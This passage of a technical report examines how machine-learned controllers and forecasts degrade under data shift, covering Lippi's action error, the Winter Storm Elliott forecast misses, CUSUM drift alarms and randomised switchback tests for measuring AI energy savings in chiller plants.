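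Methods exist to reduce this bias, for instance by allowing only models that are consistent with the known controller. But Lippi's main point is that an error remains after deployment even without it. He calls it the action error. If the network's parameters are slightly wrong, its actions are slightly wrong at every step, and the plant settles somewhere other than where the best parameters would have taken it. For small errors in a stable loop, the shift is

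Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

- Δx is the shift in the plant's state, meaning the list of quantities that describe it, such as temperatures or positions.
- θ̃ is the difference between the network's parameters and the best ones for the task.
- Λ is the effect of a small parameter change on the state after one step, by way of the control action.
- Φ is the effect of a deviation at one step on the deviation at the next, with the controllers running.
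- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.

When the state is a single quantity, all of these are ordinary numbers. Suppose Φ is 0.9, so that 90% of any deviation carries over to the next step, and the parameter error adds 0.1 at every step (Λθ̃ = 0.1). The deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and about 0.27 after three. It levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, ten times the amount added per step, because the 10% lost at each step then equals the 0.1 added. If only half of each deviation carried over, the final shift would be 0.2.

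A stable loop can still turn a small persistent error into a large shift in the measured quantity. With a PID controller in the loop, a constant disturbance would show up in the control effort instead.

The formula is a local approximation, valid only while the shift is small. It gives the distance from the ideal trajectory, not from the training data, so a badly tuned network could be far from ideal yet settle in a poor operating state that the records cover well. Neural networks also have far more parameters than a plant has inputs, so many parameter errors have no effect on the action and cause no shift.

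### Learning while the plant runs

The natural response is to let the network keep learning after deployment. The best parameters then keep changing, because they depend on the plant's operating point, which each update shifts. Lippi calls the gap between the current parameters and the best ones the tracking error.

The learning has to be slow compared with the plant, so that the plant settles before the next large change. The size of the updates also has an upper limit. If the loss has curvature L and the learning rate is γ, each update multiplies the parameter error by about 1 − γL. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires γ to be below 2/L. Above that limit, each update overshoots so far that the error grows. Lippi notes that calculating L during operation is impractical for a neural network, so in his simulation he capped the size of each update instead.

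Good control creates a second difficulty, which he calls the identifiability trap. A network needs variation to learn from, but a controller is meant to remove it, so better control makes learning slower. If a controller holds a temperature within 0.1°C of its setpoint instead of within 1°C, estimating the effect of temperature on energy use to the same precision takes about 100 times as many samples.

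Data recorded under a fixed controller are sometimes not enough to identify the plant, however much is collected. Suppose the next state is *a* times the present state plus *b* times the input, and the controller always sets the input to −0.6 times the state. The records then determine only the value of a − 0.6b. If that value is 0.45, the plant could have a = 1.05 and b = 1, which would make it unstable without control, or a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, which would let it settle by itself. Both models predict the records equally well, and the difference appears only when somebody changes the controller.

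To tell them apart, operators need to vary the plant deliberately, for example by making small random changes to a setpoint. The chiller controller that sometimes chose settings to gather new data used extra energy to do so. Operators of a stabilising controller have less freedom to experiment, since the most informative disturbance may be the one the controller is there to prevent.

### Lippi's simulation

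Lippi tested the argument on a simulated oscillator, a simple stand-in for the joint of a wearable robot. Its position *x* at each step depended on the position before it, the control input *u* and random noise *w* with a standard deviation of 0.025:

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

Because 1.05 is greater than 1, the position diverges unless a controller holds it. A conventional controller first moved the joint in a small wave between −0.3 and 0.3 for 150 samples. In that range the cubic term never exceeds about 0.004, far less than the noise, so the network had almost no chance of learning it. At a position of 1.0 the same term is 0.15, six times the noise.

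Lippi trained a small network on these data, froze it and added its output to the conventional controller's. He then commanded a much larger movement. The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs, and he compared the controllers on the other 36.

| Controller | Average squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that kept learning | 0.004 |
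| With learning that was too slow | 0.710 |
| With learning that was too fast and had no cap | 19.3 |

The frozen network's error on its training data was only 0.0001, so an engineer checking it before deployment would have found nothing wrong. In the 36 runs that did not fail, it improved on the conventional controller, so anyone who excluded the failures would have counted it a success.

Continued learning helped greatly, but only at a suitable speed. The slow learner did worse on average than the frozen network, although its results varied so widely that a few bad runs may account for most of the difference. An older kind of adaptive controller, which learns within a fixed linear structure, did nearly as well as the best network, with an error of 0.006.

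Lippi also froze a model fitted with a method designed to remove identification bias, and it still distorted the size of the movement by 48%. This is his best evidence that the action error is a separate problem. His measure of identification bias was also small in the main experiment, so that bias is unlikely to explain the failures.

The network caused less of the failure than the 64% suggests, because Lippi changed the task when he deployed the network. The larger movement would have taken the joint outside the range of the training data under any competent controller. The simulation is therefore convincing evidence that a frozen model can fail outside its training data, but weaker evidence that the model's own actions took it there. A cleaner test would have kept the task the same.

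The oscillator is also unstable by itself, while most chiller plants are stable, so a bad model there would usually waste energy without causing a runaway. It has only one variable, while a real plant has many interacting loops, where a shift in one disturbs another. Lippi recognises the limits of a one-joint model and wants tests on hardware. The formula is more useful to plant operators as a warning about slow loops than the failure rate is as a forecast.

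### Load forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Data shift caused by the outside world is easier to see in scheduling, because a forecast of electricity demand hardly affects the demand. When such a forecast fails, the cause is a change in weather, behaviour or equipment, or a gap in the model.

In spring 2020, lockdowns closed offices, shops and schools. Enverus' *What Machine Learning Helps Us Know About Power Demand Destruction During COVID-19* (2020) compared New York's load with its load in pre-pandemic hours of similar temperature and found it 10–15% lower, a drop of 1,600–2,400 MW. That implies an expected load of about 16,000 MW and an actual load of 13,600–14,400 MW. Allerman, in *How Social Unrest Showed Up in NY Power Loads This Summer*, explains that Enverus, which sells forecasts, got its expected values from machine-learning models using historical weather and demand. The state's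 grid operator, NYISO (2020), used a simpler baseline, spreading its pre-pandemic annual forecast over the days of the year according to ten years of history.

These gaps show how far demand moved, but the operators' day-ahead forecasts missed by less. In New England, Enverus estimated that load had fallen by 3–5% and soon by 7–10%, while the grid operator's average error at the daily peak was 2.71% between 16 and 27 March. This is probably because forecasters can correct day-ahead forecasts by hand, and the forecasts can draw on the previous days' load, which already reflected most of the lockdown's effect.

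Even modest forecast errors cost money. In *Reaching New Lows*, Benatia and Gingras studied New York's electricity markets from March 2020 to February 2021. Demand fell by only 3%, but the value of the real-time market, which covers differences from the day-ahead plan, rose by 23%, or $15 million. They attribute the rise to abnormally large forecast errors. They also cite a study of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, whose average day-ahead error rose to 3%, its worst in recent history.

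Benatia, in *Electricity Markets Under Lockdown*, describes the increase in New York's forecast errors as temporary. Lockdowns lasted for weeks, so each day brought more data about the new conditions. Forecasters could also reuse old data. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) proposed adding weekends from before the stay-at-home order to the training data for deep-learning models. This is sensible because electricity demand on a weekday with closed offices is rather like demand on a Saturday.

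### Load forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

Forecasters had no such time during Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. The temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 9°C to −14°C by 23 December. In their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC examined eight grid operators' demand forecasts. Many of the operators normally aim for an error of 3% or less. The forecasts made over the four days before each peak were off by an average of 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Of the 64 forecasts, 56 were too low.

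On a large grid, a small percentage error in a forecast is a lot of power. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* gives PJM's forecast for the afternoon of 23 December as almost 127,000 MW, so a 3% error would have been about 3,800 MW. Power Magazine reported the inquiry's findings that one operator's day-ahead forecast for that day was 11.6% too low and that two operators' forecasts for 24 December were as much as 5% too low.

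The operators fitted models to past load, looked for similar days in the records and, in some cases, bought forecasts from outside firms or adjusted the results by hand. The Tennessee Valley Authority's seasonal assessment used 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day. Elliott is therefore a case about fitted models in general and doesn't show that neural networks did badly. The inquiry calls AI analysis of smart-meter data a promising way to understand what drives demand.

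Most of the operators' models contained only three years of data. One operator faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its models contained no load data from such cold. The data also included few holiday weekends, and even fewer cold ones. Most operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but in the extreme cold it didn't.

Some operators later reran their forecasts with the actual temperatures, and the results were still wrong. Bad weather forecasts were therefore only part of the problem; the models also misrepresented how demand changes with cold. In severe cold, homes with heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, and their hourly demand at −23°C can be four times what it is at 0°C. A model fitted to mild winters can't capture that steep rise, just as Lippi's small wave didn't reveal the cubic term.

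The inquiry also found that operators who understood the forecasting process did somewhat better than those who treated it as a "black box". The two operators that added a margin for forecast error had the lowest errors on 24 December. Higher forecasts would have given operators a reason to start slow plants and arrange imports earlier. Better forecasts alone would not have prevented the shortage, because 90,500 MW of power plant capacity was unexpectedly out of action at the worst moment.

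Ordinary accuracy statistics gave little warning. PJM's daily peak error had exceeded 3% only once between 1 and 23 December. Even afterwards, the storm would barely change an annual average. A forecaster who misses by 2% on 363 days and by 11% on two has an average error of 2.05%. A critic quoted by S&P Global called the average "wholly inappropriate" because the large misses are what matter. The weather forecast was a much better warning. Meteorologists were predicting severe cold by 14 December, so operators could have checked days ahead whether their models' training data included such temperatures.

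### Detecting a shift from prediction errors

For shifts that develop during ordinary operation, engineers usually start with the residual, which is the measured value minus the model's prediction. Residuals scatter around zero while the model still fits, but tend to fall on one side of zero if the plant has changed.

A simple alarm on large residuals is slow to notice a small, lasting change. If it triggers at three standard deviations, a shift of one standard deviation will take about 44 samples to set it off. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations in the same direction. Let z(t) be the residual after subtracting its normal mean and dividing by its normal standard deviation. The method keeps two running totals, both starting at zero:

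C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t−1) + z(t) − k)

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t−1) − z(t) − k)

C⁺ grows when residuals are too high and C⁻ when they are too low. Subtracting the reference value *k* at every step keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. An alarm sounds when either total exceeds a threshold *h*. Standard settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. After a shift of one standard deviation, the relevant total grows on average by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per sample, so it reaches 5 in about 10 samples.

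Even with no shift, random scatter pushes one of the totals over the threshold about once every 465 samples. At one sample every five minutes, that is a false alarm about every 39 hours, or about 620 a day in a plant with 1,000 such monitors. Raising the threshold does more good than harm, as these approximate figures for a single monitor show.

| Threshold | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Time between false alarms |
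|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 samples (50 minutes) | 1.6 days |
| 8 | 16 samples (80 minutes) | 33 days |
| 10 | 20 samples (100 minutes) | 245 days |

When a cooling plant is losing efficiency, it is worth waiting another 50 minutes for an alarm to get eight months without a false one, but that delay may be too long for a controller that stabilises a process.

These figures assume that residuals are independent, which is seldom true at five-minute intervals. If the model misses the effect of a passing cloud, it will probably be wrong in the same direction for several samples, and a CUSUM counts each error as independent evidence. If the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be with independent residuals. If the correlation is 0.9 and falls by a tenth with each further step, the variance is 19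 times as large. False alarms are then many times more frequent than the table suggests.

Engineers can remove the correlation by predicting each residual from the one before and monitoring only the prediction error, but this also removes much of the signal. With a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the residuals shifts the prediction errors by only 0.23 standard deviations after the first sample. At the standard settings, detection would take roughly 150 samples, or half a day, instead of 50 minutes. Engineers should therefore leave the correlation in and set thresholds from the plant's own records of a healthy period rather than from textbook values.

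Some declines produce no residual. The two models with the same combined value of 0.45 would pass a CUSUM equally well until the controller changed. More often, refitting hides the decline. If a team refits its model every day, as with the chiller plant, each day's model incorporates the latest fouling, and the residuals return to zero while the plant keeps getting worse. Residuals from a frozen copy of an earlier model, kept only for comparison, would still show the decline.

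### What to do after a shift

Some researchers want a learned component to stop making decisions when its data look unfamiliar. Lin and Lee (2025) argue against this approach, which they call "detect and abstain", in *Monitor and Recover*. Many shifts are harmless, so a detector that flags all of them will produce needless alarms, which people learn to ignore. They cite medical monitors, where alarm fatigue has endangered patients. Abstaining also leaves nobody in charge if no human is there to take over.

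Lin and colleagues propose monitoring safety directly. In a cooling plant, a safety rule might be that the water stays below 9°C for the next half hour. If the predicted maximum is 8.2°C, the margin is 0.8°C. The monitor adds an uncertainty range to that margin, adjusts the range according to how accurate recent predictions were, and raises an alarm if the range includes a violation. In tests on simulated self-driving cars, the monitor caught most violations in time, even under distribution shift.

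For recovery, Lin and Lee propose correcting the incoming data so that they resemble the training data again. In their example, removing noise and adjusting contrast in images restored only part of an image classifier's accuracy. Neither test involved an industrial plant, and the comparison isn't neutral because it comes from a short position paper by researchers who developed both methods.

Later evidence suggests that detecting a shift is easier than adapting to it. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) trained a controller that used camera images to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A simple detector separated normal from shifted conditions almost perfectly. With its threshold set to flag 5% of normal data, it flagged more than 95% of the data from every shift tested, including previously unseen torso weights.

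Using that knowledge to walk better was much harder. The heavier torso cut the controller's score to about 26, and Zhao's best correction added only 5 to 8 points. The same kind of controller scored about 975 when the only change was doubled joint damping. Retraining the whole controller made it worse under normal conditions, and a correction trained for weaker actuators seemed to make matters worse still, although that could have been chance.

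Zhao's results leave the case for abstaining unsettled. At five-minute sampling, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 14 false flags a day, which supports Lin and Lee's complaint. But when Zhao lowered the friction or doubled the damping, the controller still walked well in both cases. A separate rule for recognising normal conditions classed about 99% of that data as normal, so a detector need not react to every harmless change.

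Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for recovery in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*. They trained a group of networks to control a simulated four-legged robot and hid a random part of the sensor data from each network. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it still produce sensible actions. The method combines the networks' proposed actions, weighting confident networks more heavily, and then trains each network towards the result at every step.

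A small offset in one joint sensor stopped the robot from walking. Over 100 episodes of practice, networks given 50% or 70% of the data recovered almost fully, but networks given all of it did not. Recovery from a dead sensor was only partial. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware, with several faulty sensors, or on shifts correlated with the controller's own actions. The last gap is serious here because Lippi describes that kind of shift. If the networks as a group have moved the plant into unfamiliar states, they may all make the same error, and training them towards their consensus would reinforce it.

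A walking robot can also fall over for 100 episodes without harm while its controller adapts, but a gas plant can't safely fail that often. Even if the controller does recover, the sensor is still faulty. Operators need an alert when the networks have adapted, because otherwise the adaptation will also hide a decline.

In a plant, abstaining rarely has to mean doing nothing. Switching to a working fallback controller sacrifices some efficiency while the doubt lasts, so Lin and Lee's strongest objection is much weaker where one is available. The objection still holds in load forecasting, because somebody has to supply a number for tomorrow. The operators who added a margin to their forecasts during Elliott found a reasonable compromise by continuing to use the model but trusting it less.

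A monitor that checks safety directly will not detect a cooling controller that loses most of its energy savings while keeping the water cold enough, because no safety rule is close to being broken. A CUSUM on energy residuals might detect the loss, provided its model can still predict how much energy an efficient plant would have used.

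## Measuring what would have happened without the component

One form of counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the energy an efficient plant would have used. Engineers can extrapolate such a baseline from records from before the AI component was installed, simulate the old controller under current conditions, or run the old controller part of the time and measure energy use. These methods differ mainly in how they handle changes unrelated to the AI, such as a fouled heat exchanger, a new chiller or a tenant moving out.

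### Before-and-after models

The standard way to measure energy savings in buildings is to compare energy use before and after a change. The main references are the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol and a guideline from ASHRAE, an American engineering society. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) explains that subtracting the later period's meter readings from the earlier period's gives a raw saving that includes the effects of weather and occupancy. Analysts therefore fit a model of energy use to the earlier period and feed it the later period's weather. The adjusted saving is the model's prediction minus the metered use.

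This needs only a meter and weather records, but an answer normally takes one to two years. It also assumes that everything missing from the model would have stayed the same. In the earlier example, the learned controller cut the energy use of a summer hour from 1,000 kWh to 870, a saving of 13%. If fouling then adds 5% to energy use under either controller, the meter shows 914 kWh and the apparent saving falls to 9%, although the true saving is still 13%.

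A new chiller causes the opposite error, which is worse for monitoring. A chiller that cuts energy use by 10% under either controller can hide a fall in the saving from 13% to 3%, as the milder summer did in that example. The model can correct for the weather, but not for a chiller installed after the period used to fit the model.

The baseline also gets older. Once the AI runs every day, nobody collects new data on how the plant performs under the old rules, so each year's calculation compares the present plant with data that is a year older. Google's comparison with its data centres before AI control had this weakness.

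*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested two heating controllers in a house against the same thermostat baseline. In the winter of 2022–23, researchers interleaved 23 days of model predictive control with 65 days of ordinary thermostat operation. They ran the reinforcement-learning controller for 23 usable days in early 2025 and compared it with the thermostat data from two years earlier. Wear on the heat pump or a change in the occupants' habits over those two years would distort the measured benefit of the reinforcement-learning controller, but not that of model predictive control.

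### Simulating the old controller

A simulation needs a model of the plant, the old controller's rules, and the actual weather and load. It doesn't interrupt the AI, and it can cover conditions too rare or too risky for a live test. It assumes the model still matches the plant and the old rules would have run as written, without operators overriding them.

Changes to the plant bias a simulation much as they bias a before-and-after model. If the simulated heat exchanger is clean and the real one is fouled, the comparison understates the AI's energy savings. Refitting the model to recent data doesn't necessarily help, because those data cover only settings the AI chose, and the model has to predict energy use under settings the old rules would have chosen.

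A building model's errors can easily be as large as the saving it is used to measure. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the best building models often miss energy use by 15% or more. If the true saving is 13%, a model that overestimates the old controller's energy use by 15% makes it look like 24%, and one that underestimates it by 15% makes it look like a 2% increase in energy use.

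Pergantis and colleagues also reviewed 12 field tests of heating and cooling controllers in homes. Among those that controlled whole buildings, savings averaged 26% when researchers compared the new controller with a simulation and 15% when they compared it with measurements. The averages give longer tests more weight. The gap suggests that simulated baselines overstate savings, but the evidence is limited. The 26% comes from about 50 days of testing in four studies, and two Danish studies account for nearly all the weight in the 15% average. Pergantis and colleagues recognise that differences in algorithms, buildings and climates could explain part of the gap.

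A simulated baseline with a constant error can still show a change in the saving. The simulation needs a regular check against days when the old controller is running, to confirm that its error has stayed constant. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), which draws on a workshop of building-control specialists, suggests that measurement standards might advise against simulated baselines altogether, but that would go too far for monitoring.

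### The DeepMind and Trane trial

A switchback test provides comparison days by alternating two controllers on the same plant over blocks of time. The chiller-plant trial that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 is a good example because its problems are documented as thoroughly as its savings.

The trial lasted three months at each of the two sites. The team modified the building management system so that it could switch safely between Trane's rules and the learned controller, and alternated them daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once every two weeks. The plant takes time to settle after a switch, so the team discarded the first two hours of data after each one.

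Alternating between the controllers doesn't give them identical weather, so the team also sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and building load. It compared the two controllers only within the same combination of bands, then averaged the differences, weighting each by the time spent in that combination. For example, if the learned controller saved 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones, and cool hours made up 60% of the time, the overall saving would be 11%.

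The learned controller kept within the operating limits about as often as Trane's rules did, so the savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites didn't come from worse cooling. The paper gives no margin of error for either figure, and both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the savings over a full year could differ.

At the site for which the paper gives a breakdown, the saving was larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because equipment near its full capacity leaves a controller few choices. A healthy controller would therefore save less in July than in October, and an operator who watched only the monthly figure could mistake the summer drop for a decline in the controller's performance. The switchback also measured a rise in the cumulative saving during one trial but could not identify the cause. The team offers three possible reasons: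 more training data, software fixes and autumn weather.

Before the test, engineers tuned Trane's rules while preparing the plants for AI. This made the baseline harder for the learned controller to beat, and the team expects that it would save more against an average plant's rules. Participants in the 2024 workshop wanted this kind of tune-up before every test, since otherwise savings from simple repairs to the old controller are attributed to the new one.

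The same problem can return later if engineers stop maintaining the old rules once the AI takes over, because the rules get worse and the measured saving rises. In the example, if energy use under the old rules rises from 1,000 to 1,090 kWh, the saving goes from 13% to 20% with no improvement in the AI. Operators should track the energy use of both controllers, corrected for conditions, as well as the difference between them.

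Trane's rules were fully deterministic, and many settings hardly changed in the historical records. A model trained on those records could predict energy use well from the weather and load alone. Early versions had low prediction error but made almost no use of the settings, so they were useless for choosing them.

The team found the flaw by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. At low load, for instance, running one chiller should take less energy than running two, but the early models predicted no difference. The team made a combined score on a few dozen such checks the main criterion for deploying a new model. They then restricted the model's inputs and trained it only on data from the learned controller's own days, even though the team had about ten times as much data from the old rules. A model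 with this flaw would also make a simulated baseline useless, because it would predict the same energy use under both controllers and therefore no saving.

When only one chiller is running, the temperature sensor at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe downstream should agree closely. In the trial, their readings drifted apart, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. Chillers also lose efficiency over months or years as their heat exchangers foul, and regain it at once after cleaning. During the experiment, the team also made several changes to the software that passed commands to the equipment.

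Alternating the controllers daily exposes both to almost the same drift and fouling, so most of the effect cancels out. Some may remain, because the learned controller had learned to correct for some sensor error, which fixed rules would not normally do. Part of its measured saving may therefore have come from this correction, and that part would disappear after the sensors were recalibrated.

### The Berkeley method

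Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have turned switchback testing into a general method for any measure that operators can easily switch on and off. *Novel M&V* (2024), from the Center for the Built Environment, describes the method and its first use, on a commercial control strategy in a Chicago building. At a fixed interval, such as each day, the building is randomly assigned to run the old strategy or the new one.

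A purely random draw can, by chance, put most of the hot days under one controller. Blocking reduces that risk by randomising within small groups of similar periods. The analyst might assign seven days in each fortnight to each controller and randomise only the order, or draw weekdays and weekends separately.

The analyst also sets stopping rules in advance, such as a minimum number of weeks, a range of weather to cover and a maximum width for the uncertainty range. These rules matter because people tend to look at results as they come in. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) warned in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* that the chance of a false conclusion grows each time an analyst repeats a test with more data. Running five evenly spaced tests at a nominal 5% error rate raises the real rate to about 14%. The Berkeley method uses a sequential test, which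 allows for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

Aswani and colleagues also required both controllers to provide the same comfort, because a controller that turns the cooling off at night will save energy even if it controls the building badly. In their tests on a Berkeley building, a learning-based predictive controller used 1.53 MWh less per day than the default, with no statistically detectable difference in comfort. A simpler schedule appeared to save 1.16 MWh, but the estimate was not statistically significant, and the pattern of comfort had changed. An operator checking an AI component for decline needs the same safeguard, because the component could keep saving energy by letting the service get worse.

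Carry-over limits how often operators can switch, because a building that has been cool all night is still cool in the morning, whichever controller takes over. Longer intervals reduce carry-over but leave fewer independent comparisons in a test of the same length. Analysts can drop the hours after each switch, as the chiller-plant team did, but with a switch every six hours that would have thrown away a third of the data.

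*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* is the largest accuracy test of randomised switching. It used two years of hourly energy data from 639 commercial buildings and added a virtual measure, which varied the chilled-water temperature with the weather, so that the true saving was known. Randomised switching improved the accuracy of the estimate by a median of 74% over the conventional before-and-after method and typically needed 36 weeks instead of 104.

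The advantage was clear when a building's operation changed for unrelated reasons, such as new occupancy patterns. Suppose a tenant leaves halfway through a test and energy use falls by 20%. A before-and-after model may include that fall in the new controller's savings, whereas random switching spreads the emptier days over both controllers. However, the measure was virtual, so the 74% shows only how well the statistics work on realistic energy data. It does not show how a real plant behaves when operators keep switching its controller.

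### Inference from few switches

A switchback test produces many readings but few independent comparisons. Ninety days of five-minute data contain almost 26,000 readings, but daily switching gives only 90 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) develops a test that is valid with few assignments and makes no assumption about the noise distribution.

In the simplest form of the test, the analyst assumes that each day's energy use would have been the same under either controller. The analyst then redraws the schedule thousands of times with the same random procedure and recalculates the difference between the controllers each time. The p-value is the share of redrawn schedules that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. To deal with carry-over, Liu and Zhong use only periods in which one controller ran throughout, and leave out the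 beginning of each.

A result at the 5% level requires at least five stretches. If each stretch is equally likely to use either controller, five stretches allow 32 equally likely schedules, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 3%. With four stretches, it can't be lower than about 6%. Strict alternation allows only two schedules, depending on which controller goes first, so this test could never give a p-value below 50% for the chiller-plant trial. Any conclusion from that trial therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else follows a two-day cycle. That is plausible for weather, but a random order would have made the assumption unnecessary.

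Liu and Zhong also provide a test for carry-over, which checks whether earlier assignments still affect readings after a chosen settling time. A positive result means the settling time is too short, but a negative result doesn't prove that it is long enough, because the test may have too little data to detect carry-over. They advise choosing the settling time in advance, from knowledge of the system. In a plant, an engineer could base it on how long the water loops and the building take to settle.

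A long run under one controller gives less information than its length suggests, because neighbouring days are correlated, just as residuals are. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, a week under one controller gives only about as much information as three independent days. It is therefore better to switch controllers often, as long as carry-over permits it.

The schedule can also coincide with a cycle in the plant. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-hailing company that alternates two policies every hour. Because a day has an even number of hours, the morning rush always falls under the same policy. Tossing a coin to choose each hour's policy solves this, but Hu shows that randomising the length of each run can do better. In the proposed design, most runs last until carry-over has faded, then end fairly soon at an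 unpredictable time.

Compared with tossing a coin for each fixed block, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% in long experiments, which makes the typical error about 18% smaller. Hu derived this result mathematically for the least favourable pattern of outcomes. A real plant may gain less, and its equipment may not tolerate the schedule. In the chiller-plant trial, for example, chillers could turn on or off no more than once every two hours.

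### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose an AI component is expected to save 12% and the operator wants to know if the saving has fallen to 6%. After correction for weather and load, daily energy use still varies with a standard deviation of 10%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the old controller runs on a randomly chosen share *p* of days, the test needs about

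N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² / [p(1 − p)]

days. Here σ is the daily noise (10%), δ is the difference to detect (12% − 6% = 6%), and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the chosen error rates. With equal alternation, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the test takes about 88 days. If the plant reverts on only 10% of days, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the test takes about 242.

The last two columns of the table give the extra energy used during the test, compared with running a healthy component every day. The unit is one day of the plant's energy use under the old controller.

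| Share of days on old controller | Length of test | Days on old controller | Extra energy if the saving is still 12% | Extra energy if it has fallen to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 days | 44 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 104 days | 31 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 136 days | 27 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 242 days | 24 | 2.9 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 459 days | 23 | 2.8 | 28.9 |

Reverting less often saves few days on the old controller. The test needs at least 22 of those days to establish the baseline, however rare the reversions are. Cutting their share from 20% to 10% saves only three days on the old controller but delays the result by more than three months. Reverting on 30% of days is almost as fast as alternating equally, and it forgoes about a third less benefit if the component is healthy.

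If testing is permanent, keeping the component off half the time would give up half of its benefit every year, which few owners would accept. Keeping it off 10% of the time gives up only a tenth. A reasonable plan is to switch it off more often after installation and major changes, then keep it off 10–20% of the time. If a signal that is easier to monitor changes, such as control effort or the model's residuals, the operator can raise that share again. The Berkeley researchers also examined continued randomisation at a different ratio once a test has met its stopping rules.

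Better correction for weather and load helps more than any change to the schedule. Halving the daily noise to 5% cuts the equal-alternation test from 88 days to 22. The calculation assumes that the expected 12% is exact. If that figure came from an earlier 88-day test, its 95% margin would be about four points either way, and a second 88-day test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the same fall. To bring that chance back to 80%, each test would have to run for about 176 days. The calculation also assumes that the saving had already fallen when the test began. If the saving declined slowly during the test, the result would show only its average over that period.

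### Functions that operators cannot simply switch off

Reverting a cooling optimiser for a day uses some extra electricity, but switching off a function that stabilises a process could damage equipment or cause a blackout, so operators may reasonably refuse to do it just to measure its effect. That risk rules out long random switchbacks for such functions, but not every comparison with the function off.

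Grid operators already use bounded tests to check one stabilising function, although it is conventional automation and not AI. A power system stabiliser adds a signal to a generator's voltage regulator to damp oscillations. SONI, the transmission system operator in Northern Ireland, provides a test template called *RfG Online PSS and Excitation Controller Testing*. Engineers change the generator's voltage setpoint by a small step and record how its power output oscillates, with the stabiliser off and then on. The stabiliser passes if the oscillations die away faster when it is on.

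Several limits keep the risk small. Under load, engineers turn the stabiliser off only at the generator's minimum output, and only for steps of 0.5% and 1%. It is on for the 2% steps and for all tests at full output. Engineers review the results at hold points before going further, and the control room can suspend the test at any time. If an oscillation is steady or growing after ten seconds with the stabiliser off, they switch it back on. If such an oscillation occurs with the stabiliser on, they switch it off and halt the test. As a last resort, they disconnect the generator.

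Such tests can measure a contribution quite precisely. Izdebski, Małkowski and Miller (2022), in *New Performance Indices for Power System Stabilizers*, compared the peak of the power oscillation with the stabiliser on and off at seven generators in Poland, Malaysia and the United States. With the stabiliser on, the peak was between 34% and 45% of its size with the stabiliser off at six generators, and 71% at the seventh. An operator who repeated the test every few years would have a direct record of any decline. If the figure at one generator rose from 39% to 60%, the stabiliser would have lost about a third of its effect, even though nothing would have looked different in normal running.

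A small test can't show how the function performs in a large disturbance, when actuators may saturate. Small tests probably reveal even less about a learned controller, whose response to a 1% step may not resemble its response to a 10% step. Similarly, the small wave in Lippi's simulation did not indicate what would happen in a larger movement. Operators would have to combine bounded tests on the real plant with larger ones in simulation.

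**Comparison across units.** A company with several similar plants can run the component at some and the old controller at others, then swap them. Experimenters who switch treatments across regions or markets have developed designs for this. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) studies designs for several units over time, and *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses the results so far to choose better-balanced assignments for the next period. Some unit still has to run without the component, so this helps only where the old controller is safe but the operator doesn't want to keep switching one plant back and forth.

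The units also have to be independent. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) explains that if a controller lets one room get colder in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heaters then use more energy. Measuring only the controlled room overstates the saving because it leaves out this extra energy. In the review by Pergantis and colleagues, studies of single rooms reported average savings of 36%, compared with 15% for whole buildings with measured baselines. Similarly, a stabiliser on one generator can damp oscillations at others on the same grid, so comparing neighbouring generators could understate its benefit.

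**Natural outages.** Components also go offline unplanned because of network failures, software updates or bad data. Each outage provides a few hours of data with the old controller running, without a deliberate test. An analyst can compare these hours with hours under the AI in the same temperature and load bands, provided the plant logs which controller was active and why control switched.

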